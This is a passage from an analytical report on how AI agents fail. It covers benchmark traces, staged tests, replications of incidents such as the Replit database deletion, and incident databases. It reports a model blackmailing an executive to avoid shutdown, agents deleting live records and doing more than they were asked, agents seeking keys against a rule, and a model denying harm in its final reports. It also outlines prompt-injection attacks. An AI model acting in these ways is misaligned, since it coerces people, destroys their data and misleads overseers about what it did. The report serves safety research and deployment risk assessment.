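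Even a detailed account of how one victim recovered data may not help the next. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data through a database command asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received, and was told the cases were very different. The PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume through Railway's API, and Railway keeps a snapshot when that happens. An agent with a database password could destroy the same bookings without deleting the volume, and Railway might then have no such snapshot to restore them from.

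## What controlled tests and demonstrations show, and how they differ from field failures

Even a detailed account of an incident can't show whether the agent would have done the same thing without the cause people blame, because nobody can rerun the incident with that cause removed. A test can repeat the same situation many times, change one part of it, and check the result against a known answer.

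Benchmarks give agents tasks with known answers, and their traces can help explain why agents fail. Staged demonstrations put an agent in a situation designed to bring out a harmful act, to find out whether the act is possible. Replications rebuild a reported incident to test whether the reported cause produces the harm. None of these tests measures how often agents fail in production, although people sometimes quote their percentages as if they did.

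### Labelling the traces of failed runs

The usual starting point for studying benchmark traces is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, using runs of seven systems in which several agents work together. They developed the categories by reading about 150 traces, then used a language model to label more than 1,600.

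MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. The first, system design, includes repeating steps and failing to recognize when to stop. The second, misalignment between agents, includes going ahead with an unclear request instead of asking about it. The third, verification, covers stopping too early and approving a result after a poor check.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, February 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs of ITBench, a benchmark for IT operations. In each run, part of a computer system had broken down, and the agent had to find the cause from alerts, logs and measurements. The agent software was built on OpenAI's Codex, and only the model varied.

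| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Average recall (share of the true causes found) | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Runs that lost the conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

The weaker models had more problems in each failed run. Kimi K2 strayed from the task in about a quarter of its failed runs, often because a tool call returned a minor error and the agent dropped the investigation to debug its own scripts.

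Comparing failed and successful runs is more useful than the counts. Kimi K2 repeated steps in over 90% of its successful runs. This makes sense because an engineer also checks a measurement several times to see whether a service has recovered. An operator who treated every repeated step as a failure would get alarms about runs that were going well.

Incorrect verification showed the opposite pattern. An appendix to a related paper, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026), reports it in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Sebin and colleagues describe a "52 percent increase" for Gemini 3 Flash, which probably means 52 percentage points. They also classify incorrect verification as fatal in one place and recoverable in another.

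Some of this difference comes from the definition of incorrect verification. An agent that checks a wrong diagnosis and approves it gets that label, so the label will be common in failed runs even if a better check would not have led to the right answer. To find out whether a better check would help, someone would have to add one and run the tasks again.

Sebin and colleagues recommend that agent software refuse to let a run finish until a tool provides evidence, such as a cleared alert, but they didn't test this on the 310 runs. They cite earlier work on MAST in which rewriting prompts improved performance by up to 15.6% and changing the system's structure by up to 53%, but these are the best results from other experiments.

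Labels like these are also less certain than they look in a table of percentages. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people familiar with agents read complete traces of failed runs and marked the agent and the step responsible. Before discussion, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models also disagree about causes when they judge a run from its final response and the correct answer, and that failed runs often finish without an error signal.

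The categories depend on how the tested systems work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that three MAST modes (repeated steps, lost history and a reset conversation) rest on the assumption that the agents share one process. They don't arise in the same form when agents belong to different people and each keeps its own records. A company that connects its refund agent to a courier's agent would need other categories, such as one for requests whose scope changes as they pass between the agents.

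### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

A deployer needs to know whether an agent will succeed repeatedly, and a single benchmark score can hide this. Jha and colleagues ran agents on the same ITBench problems several times. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, found the right answer at least once on 89% of the problems, in most runs on 74%, and in every run on 51%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate was 32 percentage points lower when it had to succeed in most runs rather than at least once.

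The 89% is a reasonable measure for a programmer who has a good set of tests, because the agent can keep trying until its code passes. In an outage, the agent has to change the live system to check a diagnosis, and a wrong change can make the outage worse.

Much of the variation came from the order in which agents looked at the evidence. When the researchers reordered an investigation to go from the symptoms to the cause, without adding any information, success in most runs improved by 14% to 70%, depending on the model. They had to know the cause to choose that order, so the test helps explain the problem but isn't a fix that operators could copy.

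METR's figures for long tasks show a similar gap. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In METR's May 2026 figures, Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours for a 50% chance of success and 3 hours 6 minutes for 80%. The 50% horizon is at least five times as long, but the exact ratio is unknown because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

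Both numbers describe the same model. The shorter one is closer to what an operator can depend on, while the longer one indicates capability. Even so, the shop would soon stop using an agent that got one refund in five wrong.

### Blackmail by design

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) contains probably the best-known staged scenario. The researchers gave a model access to email at a fictional company. From the emails, the model could learn that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and models from other companies also resorted to blackmail.

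The researchers had set up most of the conditions that made this behaviour likely. They gave the model a goal, a threat to that goal, and a secret it could use against the person responsible, and left it few other ways to act. They acknowledged that they had forced the model to choose between failure and harm, while a real workplace usually offers other options, such as asking somebody. They also warned that placing the important facts so close together may have hinted at how to use them. At the time, they knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

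An artificial scenario can also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. In another test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and about 7% of the runs where it said it was being tested. The 96% rate is therefore hard to interpret even as a description of the model, and it doesn't measure how often office assistants blackmail anyone. But the experiment shows that a model with ordinary email access can choose blackmail without being told to, which is a good reason not to rely on the model's judgement alone.

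Wang, Alam and colleagues based a later staged test on the real break-in at Hugging Face. They put 70 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 in separate containers and gave each a task that required a decryption key. Half of the agents had no key, and a note explained that it had gone to another agent by mistake. The configuration listed a message board that nobody had told the agents to use.

Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests on the board, the first 62 seconds after the first agent started. In a control run, the configuration listed a read-only copy of some files instead of the board. None of the 70 agents posted on the board, although it was still running. Posting therefore depended on the configuration listing the board, which is a more specific finding than that agents can coordinate.

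The test did not reproduce the break-in, which depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems. No agent passed a key to another, because none of the agents that held one opened the board. When the researchers added a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted. But those runs also included a sentence about scoring that does not appear in the reports of the real event.

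### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

The same project, ROGUE-AI, rebuilt other reported incidents as experiments. Each replication has two versions of an offline environment. One contains the hazard that the report blames, and the matched control is the same except for that hazard. Wang, Alam and colleagues define the effect as

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)],

where h is the harm, H is the hazard, and "do" means that the experimenter puts the hazard in or takes it out. If agents cause harm in 6 of 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of 15 without it, the estimated effect is 40 percentage points.

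Before testing any model, the researchers ran a script of reckless actions, which had to cause harm in the version with the hazard and none in the control. A program compared the files, tools and prompts to check that the two versions differed only in the hazard. After each session, code checked the database, files or sent mail for harm, without relying on the agent's account.

In the Replit replication, a user asks the agent to fix a search function in a demo application during a code freeze. The project includes a note that the live site and the tests share one database. The test program deletes and recreates a table in that database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix erases 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

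Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This supports the claim that the shared database was a cause. The freeze applied in both versions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the freeze mattered. It also can't establish what Replit's agent did in July 2025, because the researchers had no access to the company's logs.

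The "about half" figure averages models that behaved very differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in 66 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped them in one of three sessions with the researchers' agent software and in none of three inside Claude Code, where it stopped to ask for permission.

### What counts as a reproduction

Wang, Alam and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and report that 89% of the replications reproduced the harm. A replication counts as successful if at least one model caused the harm in at least one session, and some of the models that did were not current.

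| Outcome | Replications | Share of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five main models caused the harm | 57 | 53% |
| Only an older or weaker model did, with the replication unchanged | 23 | 21% |
| A model did after the researchers revised the replication | 16 | 15% |
| No model did | 12 | 11% |

The revisions followed rules, and the controls received the same changes. Some revisions gave the agent more turns, and others restored a product detail missing from the first version. Still, the 89% mainly shows that the reported incidents are plausible. In the main tests, 32 replications met the researchers' statistical standard for a difference from the control.

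Seven of the 12 incidents that no model reproduced involved deletions or cloud operations. The published reports describe the destructive command but little of the conversation that led to it, so the researchers had to guess the context. Failing to reproduce one of these incidents is therefore weak evidence against the original report.

The five main models were two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (luna and sol), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. The low rate in the control sessions rules out the possibility that these agents cause damage whatever the circumstances.

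Harm rates depended much more on the incident being replicated than on the model. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation, and differences between models explained 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and no model caused harm in 51. A deployer would gain less from switching among these five models than from removing the hazard.

Newer models may widen the difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions across 63 replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the five other models on the same replications. The comparison is incomplete because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 replications and a setup error left out 15 more.

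The choice of incidents limits what all these percentages can show. The researchers grouped 199 eligible incidents by setting and cause, then took the one or two best-documented cases from each group before adding others. A group of 27 similar incidents may therefore add little more to an average over the replications than a group of one, so the average doesn't reflect how common each kind of incident is. Poorly documented failures were also less likely to be chosen.

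AI agents also found the reports, labelled them, and built and reviewed the tests. A person read 30 of the labelled incidents and agreed with every label for attacker and root cause. The agents were less reliable at building tests. When a model from another company rebuilt the tests for 11 incidents without seeing the originals, the overall harm rates were similar (11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33). But in five of the 11 cases, the incident repeated in one version and not in the other. The overall harm rate may therefore be reliable even if the result for a single incident is not.

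In a trial, the automatic review rejected all eight faulty builds but also 11 of 18 sound ones. Even so, seven of the 108 replications in the study lacked a control that differed only in the hazard, and five of those seven are among the 32 that met the statistical standard.

### Warnings that name the hazard

Wang, Alam and colleagues suspected that agents cause much of this harm because they don't recognise the hazard. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions from two of the models, the agent had read evidence of the hazard, such as a list of files with a size of zero, but its text didn't mention the danger before it acted.

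To test the explanation, the researchers took the 7 to 11 replications each model had repeated most often and added a note after every tool output. In the Replit case, the note stated that the tests would drop the production database.

| What the researchers added | Share of sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note of the same length | 83% to 98% |
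| The fact, without its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| The user's rule, repeated | 67% to 80% |
| The fact and its consequence | 2% to 62% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest figure in the last row, having caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. The results for the neutral note show that an interruption alone made little difference. Repeating the rule against changing live data didn't help much either, perhaps because an agent that doesn't know its tests touch live data has no reason to think it is breaking the rule.

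When the agent had a safe way to do the job, such as a command that ran the tests on a temporary database, but had to find it itself, the rate of harm stayed between 67% and 100%. The rate fell to between 17% and 60% when the task named the safe option.

These results come from replications chosen because the models kept failing them, so the reductions would be smaller in ordinary work. A larger problem is that somebody has to know about a hazard to write a warning about it. If anyone at the company had known that the tests shared the live database, separating the two would have been better than adding a warning. Warnings are more useful when a tool can determine the consequence itself, such as by counting the records a command is about to delete.

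### Attackers in tests and accidents in the field

Many safety tests for agents concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the agent reads. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of public reports about agents, audited one such benchmark, InjecAgent, and found that all 1,054 test cases depend on an attacker.

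There are many cases because they combine 17 tools with 62 attacks. They cover three of the registry's twelve categories for where an agent can fail: office assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186). The registry contains 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which harmed someone.

InjecAgent's designers set out to test prompt injection, so leaving out accidents isn't a flaw in their work. But a good score isn't evidence that an agent is safe for ordinary work. Kumar and colleagues audited only this benchmark, and their employer sells security products for agents. Other benchmarks do test accidents, including the one behind *Overeager Coding Agents*.

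Among the incidents collected for ROGUE-AI, the attacks that researchers demonstrated were very different from the failures that caused real harm. Of the 199 eligible incidents, 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, and 76 of those were prompt injection. Another 72 incidents had caused harm in real use. Sixty-two of these involved no attacker, and only two of the 72 were prompt injection.

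Data loss was the most common harm, occurring in 32 of the 72 cases. The two main causes were acting on the wrong target, such as a live database mistaken for a test one (23 cases), and taking a drastic step without the approval or limit that a person would have faced (21). In ten cases, agents went beyond the scope of their task to pursue a goal. That kind of behaviour was more common in the incidents from AI companies' own evaluations, at 21 of 30.

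The researchers left out incidents in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, which raises the share without an attacker (62 in 72). They also left out failures of a vendor's own infrastructure, so the count doesn't include the many outages in public bug reports. Some attacks are probably missing too, because stolen data is easier to miss than an empty database.

Eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the part of 2026 that the collection covers, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. As with the monthly complaints about coding agents, the increase may reflect only wider use and more reporting.

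The replications add evidence that doesn't depend on who reports what.

| Model | No attacker | Untrusted instructions, such as prompt injection | Malicious or altered component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% |

All five models caused more harm without an attacker than under prompt injection, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so by only one point. Attacks through a component succeeded most often, since the user had asked the agent to install or use the component and the agent had little reason to suspect it. When all kinds of attack are combined, three of the five models caused more harm with an attacker than without one. The results therefore support testing for accidents as well as attacks.

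### Trigger, visibility, frequency and remedy

In a staged attack, someone wants the agent to fail and prepares text to make it fail. In the blackmail scenario, the researchers supplied a motive and an opportunity. Field failures more often start with a normal request and a hazard that was already there. Wang, Alam and colleagues went back to the first harmful step in 208 sessions and had the same model choose again after a single change. Removing the request for that step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the harm in 63 sessions. Showing the agent the hazard did the same in 53, whether the warning came early or late. In another 42, nearly all from two models, the agent took the step despite the warning.

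A tester knows what should have happened and can check automatically, while an operator often starts with the agent's own report, which can leave out the damage. In the replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. Checking can also be hard. In a rebuilt version of the iCloud document-loss incident, both Codex and Claude Code deleted the originals in all three of their sessions. The placeholders passed the check the user had asked for, so even an agent that followed instructions carefully would have reported success.

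Every session in a replication contains the hazard, but in production most runs may never meet it. If one run in 1,000 does, and the agent goes wrong in 25% of those, the hazard causes harm about once in 4,000 runs. If one run in ten does, it causes harm about once in 40. The test measures the 25%, but the deployer has to estimate how often runs meet the hazard by looking at the agent's permissions, data and tasks. Benchmarks have the same limitation, because their designers choose the mix of tasks and usually leave out the easy ones that make up much of a working day.

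Defences against prompt injection check for instructions from an outsider, but most of the recorded accidents involved no such instructions. Limits on what the agent can do work against both prompt injection and accidents. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, none of the five models caused harm in 27 sessions each, although GPT-5.6-luna finished only seven of its 27 tasks.

The simulated user approved an action only if the task had asked for it, and never got tired or approved a request without reading it. In the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, real users approved requests that didn't make clear what would happen. Keeping production passwords away from the agent doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it doesn't help with an outage or a job that never starts. For those, an operator still needs the same retries, alarms and restart tests that other software needs.

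## How incident databases are compiled and what they contain

Replications like the one of the Replit deletion need real cases, and incident databases are an obvious place to look for them. Four databases cover AI of every kind, from self-driving cars to deepfakes: the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC (short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. The newer Agent Incident Registry covers agents and closely related systems.

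Incident databases don't share a definition of an AI incident. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), no consensus on one had emerged by July 2025. The same event can therefore be recorded as an incident in one database, recorded as a hazard in another and absent from a third.

### From a published story to a record

Anyone can send a published report to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether it describes a new event or adds to one they already have. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. One incident can have many reports, and editors normally add a later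 lawsuit or apology to the existing record.

These rules exclude most of what appears in bug trackers and operators' logs. An outage doesn't count unless someone documents a serious consequence, even if thousands of users complain. An error that somebody catches in a test or a private draft usually doesn't count either.

A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors can record a case where a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but they usually don't record one where the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. For the refund shop, a batch of duplicate refunds could count as a near miss if a clerk stopped it, but not if an automatic limit did. The database therefore contains little evidence about built-in safeguards that worked.

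AIAAIC also accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis (quoted in Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*). But it also collects controversies. One entry covers a business ethics and copyright dispute over Adobe training its image generator on competitors' images, which involved no obvious accident.

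The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a mostly automatic process. A news service called Event Registry groups articles about the same event. Language models sort each group into incident, hazard or unrelated, then classify its articles one by one, and the group gets the most common label. For example, if two of three articles describe a hazard, the group is labelled a hazard. Another model writes the summary and metadata from three articles. To find duplicates, the software retrieves the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a model checks whether any match.

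The software writes the summary when it adds the event, and it collects further articles for only four days. Later coverage is likely to become a separate event. If the monitor still worked this way in April 2026, that would explain why its entry on PocketOS is out of date.

MIT uses a language model to score the severity of ten kinds of harm in the AI Incident Database's reports and to suggest possible causes. It doesn't collect incidents of its own, so finding a case in both sources isn't independent confirmation.

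| Database | Who decides what goes in | What one record covers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Human editors | One event or connected episode | 1,505 on 17 June 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Human reviewers | One incident or controversy | 2,249 on 17 June 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Language models | One group of similar news events, labelled incident or hazard | No total given; 10 or 30 added a day |
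| MIT tracker | Takes its cases from the AI Incident Database | One incident from that database | Depends on that database |

The OECD gives both daily figures in the same document and doesn't reconcile them. They correspond to roughly 300 or 900 additions a month. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025, and the database grew by about 36 a month from then until June 2026. These rates don't measure how dangerous AI is, because the OECD's software processes news every day and includes hazards, while the AI Incident Database depends on people to submit and edit each case.

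The two databases with human reviewers overlap only partly. In June 2026, researchers compared records with "agent" in the title and found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database. Of the 30 different incidents these records covered, only six appeared in both databases, so someone looking for precedents should search both.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built their registry because general databases rarely record details specific to agents, such as what authority the agent had or what triggered the failure. They searched 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories, vendors' disclosures, academic demonstrations, and press and legal records. They found 602 candidates disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

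Every record must quote a source that the researchers could open, and they set aside another 52 leads that lacked one. The quotation shows that someone made the claim, but the researchers did not try to reproduce the events. Records also represent very different amounts of damage, since a malware campaign with many victims and a single deleted database each count as one record.

The most useful part of the registry is that it labels how an event became public separately from whether it involved actual harm. In a "responsible disclosure", someone finds a weakness in a product and reports it so that the vendor can fix it.

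| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The 38% in the last row combines two kinds of record with very different rates of harm. Events from real use (the first two rows) involved harm in 179 of 202 cases, or 89%, while disclosures and demonstrations involved harm in 5 of 285, or 2%. This difference is unsurprising, because accidents tend to become public when they hurt someone, while researchers usually try to publish a weakness before anybody exploits it. The 38% therefore doesn't show how often agent incidents cause harm, or how likely an agent is to cause it.

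The overall share of records with harm therefore depends on how many records of each kind the compilers happened to find, and it can change even if the agents are equally dangerous. If the compilers had found another 199 responsible disclosures, again with two cases of harm, the share would be 186 of 686, or 27%. If they had left out disclosures and demonstrations, it would be 89%.

The share of records that involve realised harm depends on which sources are included. A generative AI system itself acted in 336 of the records, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. One security research website supplied 75 of the 336, none with realised harm. Excluding that website raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

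### Why harm seems to rise with autonomy

In the same 336 records, the share with harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues label autonomy by what the agent did in the event, regardless of how it was marketed. For example, they call the Replit agent semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a task a user had given it.

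The table below regroups their counts. "Real use" combines attacks in real use with failures without an attacker.

| Autonomy | Records | With realised harm | From real use | Harm in real use | Harm in disclosures and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| A person approves actions | 25 | 8% | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
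| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

The share of records with harm rises almost in step with the share that come from real use. Among records from real use, harm shows no clear trend across levels of autonomy. It occurred in 6 of 7 cases for assistants and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares with harm for the full registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of routes to disclosure. The adjusted shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, although some rest on only one or two records from real use.

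This doesn't show that autonomy is safe. Fully autonomous agents may have more records from real use because they cause more accidents, or security researchers may prefer to test assistants, which would fill that row with harmless demonstrations. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know how many agents were in use at each level of autonomy and how much work they did, and the registry contains neither figure.

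The 487 records also can't establish which safeguards work. For 390 of them (80%), the sources don't show whether a control worked or failed. The agent's level of access to its tools is unknown in all 487. Kumar and colleagues also note that controls that work are seldom reported, so twenty records of agents getting past an approval step would not show that approval steps usually fail.

The labels are fairly uncertain. One person assigned or decided them, and a second checked every record with the first person's labels in view, so the researchers could not measure independent agreement. They marked 113 records as debatable on who or what acted. As labelled, 33% of the records in which an AI system acted involved harm, but that share could be anywhere from 27% to 42%, depending on how one resolves the debatable records.

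The researchers disclose their employer's security business as a conflict of interest, and a planned corrections process independent of the company was not yet running in September 2026. Both are reasons to check individual records before relying on them. The main result, about disclosure routes, does little to promote the company's business, because it implies that the registry's totals should not be treated as a measure of danger.

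### Failures between people and agents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the general databases to study how agents interact with the people around them. They searched all 3,754 records in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database for product names, an "agentic" tag and words in the title, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then read the sources and excluded 255 candidates, 135 because they involved no agent, 52 because no failure or harm had actually occurred, and 68 because the problem did not arise in the interaction with people.

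The remaining 695 incidents include a smart speaker playing loud music at 2 am, cases involving companion chatbots, and a fatal crash involving a car's driver assistance system. Much more counts as an agent here than a model that chooses and calls software tools. In 453 of the incidents (65%), a person was involved at each step, which the researchers call low autonomy. In the other 242, the AI system acted on its own for longer.

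The researchers developed 12 types of failure and placed them in three stages. An incident can have more than one type.

| Stage and failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **While the agent works** | | | |
| People don't know it is an AI, or what role it has | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| People can't tell where information came from | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| People can't see what it is doing | 38 | 19 | 19 |
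| People can't easily pause or limit it | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| It does more than the user asked | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| **When something goes wrong** | | | |
| Nobody notices before the error spreads | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| There is no time to step in | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Those affected can't repair the damage | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| **Over time** | | | |
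| Its behaviour drifts | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| It keeps using authority given for something else | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| People come to depend on it in unhealthy ways | 54 | 49 | 5 |

In the most common type of failure, an agent does more than the user asked. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In another case, a director at Meta watched an agent delete her email and could not stop it from her phone. It had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and ended the program. Agents can also harm people who don't use them. One that was exploring a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the place.

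Agents exceeded the request in 38% of the incidents at each level of autonomy. People had no time to step in during 1% of the low-autonomy incidents and 22% of the others. Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences, because the data cover only published incidents. The difference in time to step in makes sense, though, since a person who takes part in every step has more chances to object.

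The researchers' main argument is harder to accept in full. They found all 12 types of failure at both levels of autonomy, and conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of a failure without determining whether one occurs. But a type counts as occurring at both levels even with six cases at one and 54 at the other. Its presence at a level shows that it is possible there, but is little evidence of how often it occurs or how much damage it does. The researchers also acknowledge that they built their categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases. A deployer would be unwise to remove an approval step on this evidence, and the researchers don't recommend it.

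The researchers labelled incidents fairly consistently. Two people coded 139 of them separately, and their agreement (kappa) was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the types of failure and 0.95 for autonomy. The researchers also checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of all the relevant ones. All 23 fitted the existing categories, which suggests that the list of failure types is more reliable than the incident counts.

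The study also repeats its sources' mistakes about what happened after an incident. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite the PocketOS deletion to illustrate why some actions can't be undone, although Railway recovered the data.

### How consistent the labels are

It can be hard to tell from news stories whether an incident harmed anyone. Staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, have added their own labels to records in the AI Incident Database. In an early set of 100 records, shown on the database's site, 41 are labelled "harm caused" and 15 "near miss". The other 44 are unclear or unknown.

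CSET later had two people classify each incident independently, followed by peer review and random checks. Mistakes still happen, according to the notes on these labels in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, and readers are asked to report them. More careful labelling helps when readers interpret a story differently, but it can't add facts the story left out.

Agarwal and Nene audited AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database in May 2024 and found that they shared only six fields, such as the title, date and developer. They also looked at six AIAAIC entries from that year and thought three might not be incidents, depending on the definition. One of the three was about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions.

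The databases are also harder to combine because they record dates differently. *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) lists a beginning and an end date among the AI Incident Database's fields, but only a year for AIAAIC. It also lists a level of autonomy for the AI Incident Database. Wang, Zhu and colleagues say that neither database records autonomy. They are right about the basic record but overlook an optional set of labels.

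In the 2024 audit, four named submitters accounted for about half of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents. Richards and colleagues note that the most active submitters are current or former editors. A rise in reports about one kind of AI may therefore reflect what a few people had the time and interest to look for.

Totals can change when no new incidents have occurred. If editors discover that two names refer to the same company, they merge the company's entries and its incident count goes up. They may also record a coordinated campaign as one incident and a well-documented event within it as another. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that merging entries can change counts and advise them to note the date of the data they used.

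### What the databases are good for

The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation, where investigators publish detailed findings so that the whole industry can avoid repeating a failure. Richards and colleagues agree with critics that news reports rarely contain enough technical detail to allow this. The editors began collecting responses from the companies involved to help fill the gap, but only 5.8% of the incidents added after that have one.

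Richards and colleagues describe a study that identified 24 sources of risk in a fatal crash involving a self-driving car, some of them technical and others organisational or cultural. This analysis was possible because regulators had published investigations of the crash, whereas most failures of office software get no such investigation.

The maintainers claim less for their databases than some users do. Atherton and McGregor describe theirs as most reliable as a map of documented events and public claims, and least reliable as a statistical census. They warn that a lack of records for a country or industry doesn't mean that nothing has gone wrong there. The OECD calls its news-based collection a subset of all incidents and a useful starting point. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses news data for a purpose it suits, tracking how media attention shifts between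 14 themes.

The editors of the AI Incident Database also have a reasonable defence for changing their admission rules. They point out in their criteria that computer scientists and philosophers have never agreed on what artificial intelligence is, so they judge reports by a set of rules that grows with experience. This lets them handle products that nobody foresaw. However, an incident admitted in 2026 may have passed a different test from one admitted in 2021, which makes comparisons between years less reliable.

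Selection matters much less to someone who only wants to know what can go wrong. One well-documented record, even an unrepresentative one, can show that an agent is able to find and use a forgotten password. A developer about to let an agent delete files can look up earlier deletions and build a test from them, as the ROGUE-AI team did with 96 incidents. Kumar and colleagues suggest using their registry to check which kinds of failure a set of tests misses, as they did with InjecAgent.

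The 12 types of failure can serve as a checklist in the same way. For the refund agent, the shop could ask what its staff can see during a run, which permissions carry over to the next task, and whether anyone can recall a payment. It should also ask how long the money takes to leave the account after the agent's decision. If that takes two seconds, the shop could hold each refund for ten minutes to give a clerk time to cancel it. The delay would hardly bother a customer waiting for £38.

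## What missing reports do to an estimate of deployment risk

The shop has looked up other companies' deletions but still doesn't know how likely its own agent is to cause one. Counting database records won't help much, because some kinds of failure are far more likely than others to be recorded. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues warn that no count in their registry is an estimate of how often incidents happen.

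### Six stages between a failure and a record

*A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident's route into a public database as a funnel with six stages. Someone has to notice the harm (detection) and recognise it as an AI failure (attribution). Someone has to make a record that survives (recording), and the record has to reach a person who reports it (disclosure). The database then has to pick up the report (capture), and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

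Suppose the shop's agent also writes a weekly summary of returns, and a silent fault makes it leave out one supplier's lamps, so the shop keeps ordering lamps that break. The manager may never notice, or may blame the supplier. If she traces the mistake to the agent, she will probably correct the summary without recording the error, and she has little reason to tell outsiders. Even if she wrote a blog post about it, someone would have to submit it to a database, and the editors might decide that a few bad orders don't amount to harm.

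Mengesha and colleagues list six biases: visibility, detection, incentives to disclose, media interest, geography and language, and how well victims can make themselves heard. The biases act across the stages and their effects multiply, so a failure with a modest disadvantage at every stage can have almost no chance of being recorded.

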